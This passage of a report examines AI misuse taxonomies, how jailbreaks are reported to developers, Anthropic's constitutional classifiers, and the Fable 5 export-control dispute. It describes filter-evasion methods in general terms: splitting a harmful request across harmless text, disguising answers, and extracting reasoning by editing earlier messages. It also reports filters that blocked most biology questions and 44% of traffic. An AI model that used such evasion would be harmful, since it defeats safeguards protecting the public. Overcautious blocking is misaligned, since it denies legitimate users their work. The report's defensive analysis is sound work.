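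When Guru and colleagues classified the banned accounts, they found that ATT&CK had no codes for an AI system that runs an attack through its stages, changes plan as it goes, or acts without human intervention. Every one of their observations did fit an existing category, which is unsurprising because they were looking for techniques to match to ATT&CK.

The espionage group with the highest risk score had a list of codes much like a medium-risk account's, so an analyst who compared only the lists would have had no reason to look at this group first. Anthropic is developing its own signals for detecting such behaviour, and in June 2026 Guru and colleagues wrote that the company was talking with MITRE about extending ATT&CK. They would like new categories that cut across the existing ones and describe how an attacker links techniques.

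MITRE's October release added what it calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the additions. Both describe giving instructions to an AI system, so neither would cover the use of one to manage an attack.

ATT&CK does have an entry for the espionage operation as a whole, under the name "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign". MITRE also lists part of it under generated content, because Claude Code documented the attack in detail as it proceeded. A reader who looks up the campaign can learn that AI ran much of it, but without a code for orchestration, analysts cannot easily find or count similar campaigns.

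One argument against simply adding orchestration to ATT&CK as another technique is that the existing techniques are mostly things an attacker does to reach an immediate aim, such as stealing a password, whereas orchestration is a way of organising those things. Another is that a company under attack may be unable to tell whether a person or a model issued each command, whereas Anthropic can tell because it runs the model. Categories that cut across the existing techniques would solve the first problem, but the victim's analysts would often have to leave them blank.

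New versions of ATT&CK create another difficulty. Guru and colleagues used version 18, which MITRE replaced with version 19 on 28 April 2026, five weeks before they published. The new version split the defense evasion tactic into stealth and the impairment of defenses. Guru and colleagues had reported that 84.4% of the accounts used defense evasion, more than any other tactic. That percentage has no direct equivalent in the current version. Anthropic could recalculate it from its records, but an outsider could not, because many accounts may have used both stealth and impairment.

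### Sharing hashes of known material

Trust and safety teams can already share knowledge without elaborate categories. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) passes hashes of child abuse images between platforms. It received more than 20 million reports of such material in 2024, according to Kelley and colleagues. For terrorist material, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a shared database, which held 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in early 2024.

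Platforms generally use perceptual hashes, which they compute from the visible pattern of a picture, so a smaller or slightly altered copy gets the same hash or a very similar one. Once a person has confirmed that an image shows child abuse, another platform can find copies and act on them with little further debate. It helps that such images were illegal in all but ten countries in 2023, although definitions differ. Definitions of violent extremism vary more from country to country, but the GIFCT database still works, so hash sharing doesn't require complete agreement.

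Prompts and conversations are much harder to match, partly because a model can write endless versions of the same message. Suppose a message has 12 places where the model can choose between three phrasings. The number of possible messages is

$$3^{12} = 531{,}441$$

These versions of one short message outnumber the distinct items in the GIFCT database. Looser matching would catch more of the versions, but also more innocent messages that resemble them.

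A verdict on one conversation also doesn't carry over to the next. A copied abuse image remains abuse material whoever uploads it, but a request for a tender message in the voice of a lonely engineer may come from a scammer, a novelist or a real engineer. Investigators can tell them apart only from other facts, such as the 40 profiles. Another company usually holds those facts, and sharing whole conversations to establish them would expose a great deal about innocent customers.

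Exact matching can still catch people who paste a well-known prompt. Hong and colleagues released a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, about as many entries as GIFCT has distinct items. A company could compare incoming prompts with it using little computation. But developers patch published prompts, as Timm and colleagues noted, so most matches might be attempts that would have failed anyway.

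Romance scam investigators can share the accounts and addresses that a scammer has to reuse. In a joint project, Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre referred 377 websites, WhatsApp accounts, email addresses and social media profiles for removal or blocking. It also referred 1,004 suspicious transactions and 168 cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The hypothetical scammer can produce new messages with almost no effort, but setting up a new wallet or 40 new profiles takes a little more work. An AI company that investigated him could pass on any wallet address he had typed into the chatbot, and a cryptocurrency exchange could act on it without needing to understand role-play jailbreaks.

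However, a shared wallet address is useless against the next scammer, who has a different wallet. A description such as "role play, used to write dating messages for many profiles at once" might help another company recognise him. A taxonomy therefore has an advantage over a hash here, provided the companies understand its terms the same way.

### One taxonomy or several

The best argument for a single taxonomy is that people could add up figures from different companies. If one company reports romance scams as fraud, another as fake accounts and a third as social engineering, nobody can tell whether such scams are increasing. Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data* describes fraud investigators and cybersecurity analysts as having worked separately, with different terms and different ideas of how an attack unfolds. F3, the MITRE framework,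 tries to bring the two groups together, and it shows that a common taxonomy is possible when the groups are pursuing the same criminals.

A taxonomy for all AI misuse would have to cover far more. Seven families of techniques, 12 hazards and 15 tactics make 1,260 combinations, even without company policies, and most would be empty or absurd. The parts also change at different speeds and for different reasons. A new law may require a company to rewrite its policy overnight, but the technique of role play would not need a new name.

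The alternative is to keep several taxonomies and translate between them. MITRE already publishes such translations. One row in a MITRE mapping links another scheme's category, developing an email for purposes such as phishing, to ATT&CK's category for written content, and describes the two as "related" rather than identical. Someone who knows that an attacker wrote a phishing email can record it as written content, but a record of written content doesn't show that the attacker wrote a phishing email, because it could also refer to a dating profile or a forged job advertisement.

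Mappings between frameworks also need to be updated as the frameworks change. F3 was released on 9 April 2026 with seven tactics, including ATT&CK's defense evasion. Nineteen days later, ATT&CK split defense evasion into two tactics. Anyone who combines data from the two frameworks now has to decide which of the two new tactics applies to each F3 defense evasion case.

On balance, several taxonomies with translations between them seem the better choice, as long as organisations record each fact in its own field. A record with one field each for technique, harm, policy violation and stage of the operation needs only a few dozen labels, and each team can search the field it cares about. Hong and colleagues do something similar on a smaller scale by linking separate taxonomies of attacks, defences and model weaknesses. However, somebody has to fill in every field, and a moderator with three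 minutes per case may reasonably skip the technique.

Evidence that people use these taxonomies is mostly indirect. Anthropic contributed its ATT&CK analysis to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The named collaborators on F3 include Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking Group, but no dating company or social network. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, rates ATLAS "Assess", which recommends looking into it but does not go as far as recommending adoption. None of this measures how many trust and safety teams use any of the taxonomies.

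Using the same taxonomy doesn't guarantee using it in the same way, either. In an abstract on the conference page MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group complains that most organisations stop at ATT&CK's broad techniques, and that vague or inconsistent descriptions of what attackers actually did make it harder to build detectors. This is one practitioner's opinion, but researchers could test the consistency of labels with Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement they already use for judges:

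$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose two analysts label the same 100 prompts, each marks 80 as role play, and their labels match on 80 prompts. Random labeling in the same proportions would produce about 68 matches, because $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Kappa is therefore $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) \approx 0.38$, which is fairly low even though the analysts agree on 80% of the prompts.

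A good test would have jailbreak researchers and trust and safety staff classify the same conversations, then use kappa to measure agreement within each group and between the two. If each group agreed internally but not with the other, a mapping between their categories might be enough. If members of the same group disagreed, their categories would need clearer definitions before anyone tried to map them.

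## How a reported jailbreak becomes a working safeguard

A jailbreak improves a service only if somebody changes the service because of it. This usually takes six steps, and a finding can stall at any of them:

| Step | What has to happen | Why it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder tells the developer | There is no suitable channel, or its terms put the finder off |
| Reproduce | The developer's staff get the same result | The model has changed, or a different model gave the answer |
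| Judge severity | Staff decide how much harm the jailbreak could do | The finder and the developer disagree |
| Fix | Engineers retrain the model or a filter | The change stops only the exact method in the report |
| Check | Engineers look for false positives and try the attack again | The fix blocks too many innocent customers, or a variant still works |
| Deploy | The fix reaches the live service | It needs too much computing power, or contains a bug |

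Managers who don't want bad news before a launch can hold up any of these steps.

### Reporting a jailbreak

In an August 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue that many findings stall at the first step. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the non-profit MATS Research, has found universal jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which publishes the AI Security Leaderboard.

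In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but he had no way to find out.

The essay describes these channels as of August 2026:

| Developer | Channel for outsiders | Main drawback |
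|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bug bounty | Participants need Anthropic's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has fixed |
| Anthropic, for cyberattacks using Fable 5 | Open programme without a non-disclosure agreement | No payment |
| OpenAI, for the same four kinds of weapon | Bug bounty | A non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings |
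| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form in the product | No place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | None listed | Its programme for reporting security flaws excludes jailbreaks |

Non-disclosure agreements are meant to keep criminals from learning of a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. But a universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and a researcher who has signed one company's agreement may not be free to warn the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. Researchers also take a risk by testing at all, because trying to get harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies.

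Google has defended its approach by saying such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also suspect that companies stay silent for legal reasons, because a written record of a known danger could help someone who later sues for negligence. This is plausible, but they offer no internal evidence that a company has ignored a report for that reason.

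They want developers to make four changes now:

- Non-disclosure agreements should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their criteria for severity, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
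- Developers should regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with one another.

One longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, an organisation that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would check who was submitting a jailbreak, grade it and notify every affected developer at once. After a limited period for repairs, the finder could publish and receive a payment funded by the developers. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released a first version of the infrastructure, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

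A software update can often remove a flaw completely, but retraining a filter usually just makes an attack less likely to work, so publishing the attack could still help someone who wants to try a variation. The clearinghouse would also hold dangerous jailbreaks that criminals would want to steal. Even so, someone who finds a jailbreak would need to write only one report, rather than approach six companies separately as they do now.

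Paid contests and joint testing avoid some of these problems because the developer or organiser has already agreed to listen. Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic also had Gray Swan run automated tests on its successor, Fable 5.1. Only people the developer invites can take part in this kind of testing, so it complements an open reporting channel but cannot replace one.

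### From an unusable prototype to a working filter

The development of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers is an unusually well-documented success. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the filters should block and allow. For chemical weapons, it allows explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals.

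A language model without refusal training writes examples of both kinds. Software then translates, rewords and disguises them, and engineers use the results to train one filter for prompts and another for answers. When a new danger appears, staff can change the list and produce new training examples.

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty through the company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, each at least half as detailed as the answer a model without safeguards would give. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417.

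None of the 113 reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions, and nine got answers to more than six. Some of the highest-scoring ones exploited the grading more than the filters, since a very long answer could collect points through sheer volume. One at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the filter had worked, and a bug in the software around it had let the service send up to 128 more tokens after an answer was flagged.

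The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues described a successor that human red teamers had attacked:

| | Prototype | Practical version | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | About 4,720 hours by people | Automated attacks | 1,736 hours by people |
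| Result | No universal jailbreak | Under 5% of attacks succeeded, against 86% without the filters | One serious weakness, no universal jailbreak |
| Refusals on real traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% of queries |
| Extra computing | More than the practical version | 23.7% | About 3.5% of what the previous generation of filters used |

The thousands of hours of red teaming and the 0.38% in the abstract of the 2025 paper refer to different systems. The red teamers attacked only the version that refused almost half of all traffic. The 2026 study is better evidence because people attacked the same system that Anthropic measured on real traffic.

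More red teaming had exposed two weaknesses in the previous generation of filters. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer to look harmless to a filter that could not see the question. Anthropic responded with a single filter that reads the question and the answer together, which was harder to fool but used 50% more computing power.

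The engineers cut the cost by checking everything cheaply and sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive filter:

$$\text{average cost} = \text{cost of first check} + \text{share sent on} \times \text{cost of second check}$$

If the second check uses 1 unit of compute, the first check in an intermediate version used about a third of a unit and sent about 10% of traffic on to the second, so the average was about $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ units. The final version replaces the first check with a probe, a simple calculation on signals that the model produces anyway while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no compute and sends on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055 units. This is roughly an eighth of the earlier figure, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

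The evidence of greater safety is weaker than the evidence of lower cost. Red teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, with roughly a 12% chance of finding no more than one. The result also doesn't show that the final system is safer than the intermediate one, which had five weaknesses in 569,000 attempts.

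The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the benefit of the new design. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the previous generation for comparison, and it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the fall came from something other than the new design. The two studies also measured refusals differently, one by conversation and the other by query.

None of these systems is a permanent solution. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Boundary Point Jailbreaking later got past one of Anthropic's classifiers almost every time. Engineers therefore have to keep checking for new variants after they deploy a fix.

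### The Fable 5 jailbreak and the US government

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, came up with the jailbreak, which was to ask Fable to fix code rather than review it.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies called too. Kahn (2026) writes in *'Fix this code'* that it is unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long Anthropic had to respond before the government became involved.

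According to Axios' source at Anthropic, officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Miami Herald reported that the Commerce Department was using its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company switched the models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

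Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. But Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A senior official accused Anthropic of responding recklessly. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said the first call had included no details.

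Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to read Amazon's report, and she sided with Anthropic in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She wrote that the researchers had needed several manual steps to turn Fable's corrections into test scripts, and that any fix would make the model worse at defence. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model, but it is poor evidence about what Amazon had found because, by Moussouris's account, her colleagues had not read the report.

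Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the statement of 12 June had not mentioned. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. This comparison is the most specific public evidence on severity, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

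Part of the disagreement was over what makes a jailbreak serious. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that Fable's safeguards should have blocked searches for software flaws. Anthropic was arguing about uplift, meaning whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Both sides could be partly right, because a safeguard can fail without providing uplift.

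Anthropic said the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, which would start it at 0 on the company's severity scale. But officials had reason to be wary of the scale, because the company drafted it after the dispute. Anthropic can also raise a score if a jailbreak exploits a basic ability that would take a long time to fix, and Moussouris thought the ability to repair code was such an ability.

Despite this low estimate of the danger, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though that rate may not hold for variations. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong both times.

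On 26 June, the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, said the department had protected America's lead in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

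Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

### The cost of the fix

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had warned about this. Defenders whose requests triggered the filter now got help from a weaker model, while attackers could use foreign or open-weight models.

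The company later reversed part of its policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that customers may use the new version to find software flaws, but not to develop exploits for them. It says users of the company's coding tool can expect the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session. Some of this reduction comes from the rule change, so it doesn't mean the classifiers make 60% fewer mistakes on the same requests.

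Fable's biology filter had an even larger problem with false positives. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared Fable could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the filter's constitution to allow more harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, biology questions then triggered the switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. Professional researchers in fields such as virology still could not use Fable for their work.

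In both cases, Anthropic started with strict filters and relaxed them later. This order is reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic, but in the meantime the filters block legitimate work by people such as nurses and programmers. Counting new safeguards is an incomplete measure of progress, because removing an unnecessary block can also be an improvement.

### Which attacks help defenders most

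Engineers who retrain a filter have to choose which attacks to train it on. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, tested whether the attacks with the highest success rates are also the most useful for defence. They measured an attack's value by how much safer a model became when its defenders used the attack to improve it.

Attacks often overlap, which makes it hard to divide the credit. Suppose a defence built from attack A improves a safety score by 10 points, and one built from attack B improves it by 8. Using both improves it by only 11, because they expose many of the same weaknesses. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the 11 points by averaging over every order in which the defenders could have added the attacks:

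| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 | 1 |
| B first, then A | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The shares add up to 11. A defender who already uses A gains only 1 point from B, even if B looked impressive on its own. This supports Rando's complaint about papers that slightly vary a known attack, since a variation would probably add little to a defence that already covers the original.

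Ten attacks can be combined in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, including the empty combination, and measuring each would require building and testing a separate defence. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured a sample and trained a small program to predict the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that they protected by further training, a program trained on 150 to 200 combinations predicted the others fairly well.

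In a simpler experiment without Shapley values, they ranked attack families by success rate and by defensive value. They protected another open-weight model, Llama-3-8B, by adding examples from one family at a time to its instructions. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.215, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Computed strings, the family that includes GCG, had the highest success rate at 62% but came seventh in defensive value. Role play never succeeded against the unprotected model but came second in defensive value.

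A high success rate was therefore a poor guide to defensive value in this experiment. But a correlation based on ten kinds of attack is very uncertain, and the differences in value were small. Role play scored 0.890 and computed strings 0.846, so a drop of several places in the ranking could make little difference in practice.

In a third experiment, Zhou and colleagues chose groups of attacks to protect Ministral-3-8B. The score gave 80% of the weight to resisting jailbreaks and 20% to answering harmless requests:

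| How they chose the attacks | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At random, average of five groups | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Best combined value | 0.854 | 0.940 |

Without any defence, the model scored 0.196. Choosing two attacks by success rate did slightly worse than choosing at random, but choosing four that way did much better, so success rates were of some use. The search for the best combination also had an advantage, because it selected groups using the same score that the table reports.

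All three models were small, and none of the experiments used a commercial company's filters. A company could still apply the idea to its own system without revealing how its safeguards work. It would need to rebuild and retest its defence many times, which takes little computation if the defence is a set of examples in the instructions but a lot if it requires retraining a large model.

### Changes that came from misuse records

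Published attacks are only one source of ideas for safeguards. Guru and colleagues list changes that Anthropic made after studying 832 accounts it had banned, including updating its classifiers and probes to look for the techniques that the highest-risk attackers used.

Anthropic has given its most capable models filters that immediately block prohibited requests, including those to develop ransomware or steal large amounts of data. For riskier work that defenders also do, security professionals can now apply for access through a verification programme. This helps when an honest tester and a criminal ask for the same thing.

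Guru and colleagues show that the investigations led to changes. They do not report how many attacks the new filters stopped or how many innocent users the filters blocked, so readers cannot tell how well the changes work.

Investigating misuse also requires records. Anthropic kept data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days, partly so that staff could study jailbreaks, and admitted that this caused difficulties with customers. For Fable 5.1, it developed a system in which business customers store the data themselves and normally do any human review. This protects their privacy, but Anthropic's investigators will presumably see less of what happened.

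### Tracing a safeguard back to a paper

Nobody appears to have counted how often an academic finding leads to a change in a commercial service. The constitutional classifiers are some of the clearest examples of research being used this way. Sharma and colleagues name GCG among the attacks that their output filter mitigates, and drew on published jailbreaks, including those in HarmBench, to build their automated tests. They used two public collections of prompts to set the filters' sensitivity. The probes in the 2026 system also build on earlier published research.

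This shows that academic work went into the safeguards, but not what would have happened without it. Anthropic's own red teamers might have found the same attacks. Once engineers have mixed many published and private jailbreaks in one training set, even they may not know which ones improved the filter. They could estimate each attack's contribution with Shapley values, but that would require retraining the filter many times with different attacks left out.

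Some changes are easier than others to trace to a particular report. Amazon's report led directly to a new classifier, although it was unpublished company research. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier messages while keeping the record of its reasoning. Anthropic says this blocks a "publicly documented" way of extracting that reasoning to train another model. It does not name the source in its announcement, so whoever documented the method cannot point to the change as a result of their work.

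Companies have several reasons to say little. To protect the system, Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method. Non-disclosure agreements and the fear of lawsuits may also keep people quiet. Companies also have little to gain from announcing that an outsider got past safeguards they had advertised as strong.

Most of these reasons apply to the details of an attack, not to basic facts about the response. A developer could state whether a report came from a university, a bounty or its own investigators, how long the fix took, and whether the attack still failed three months later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the proposed clearinghouse to publish the number of jailbreaks, their severity and how long each developer took to fix them. If the clearinghouse also recorded where each finding came from, researchers could start to measure how much of their work reaches a live service.
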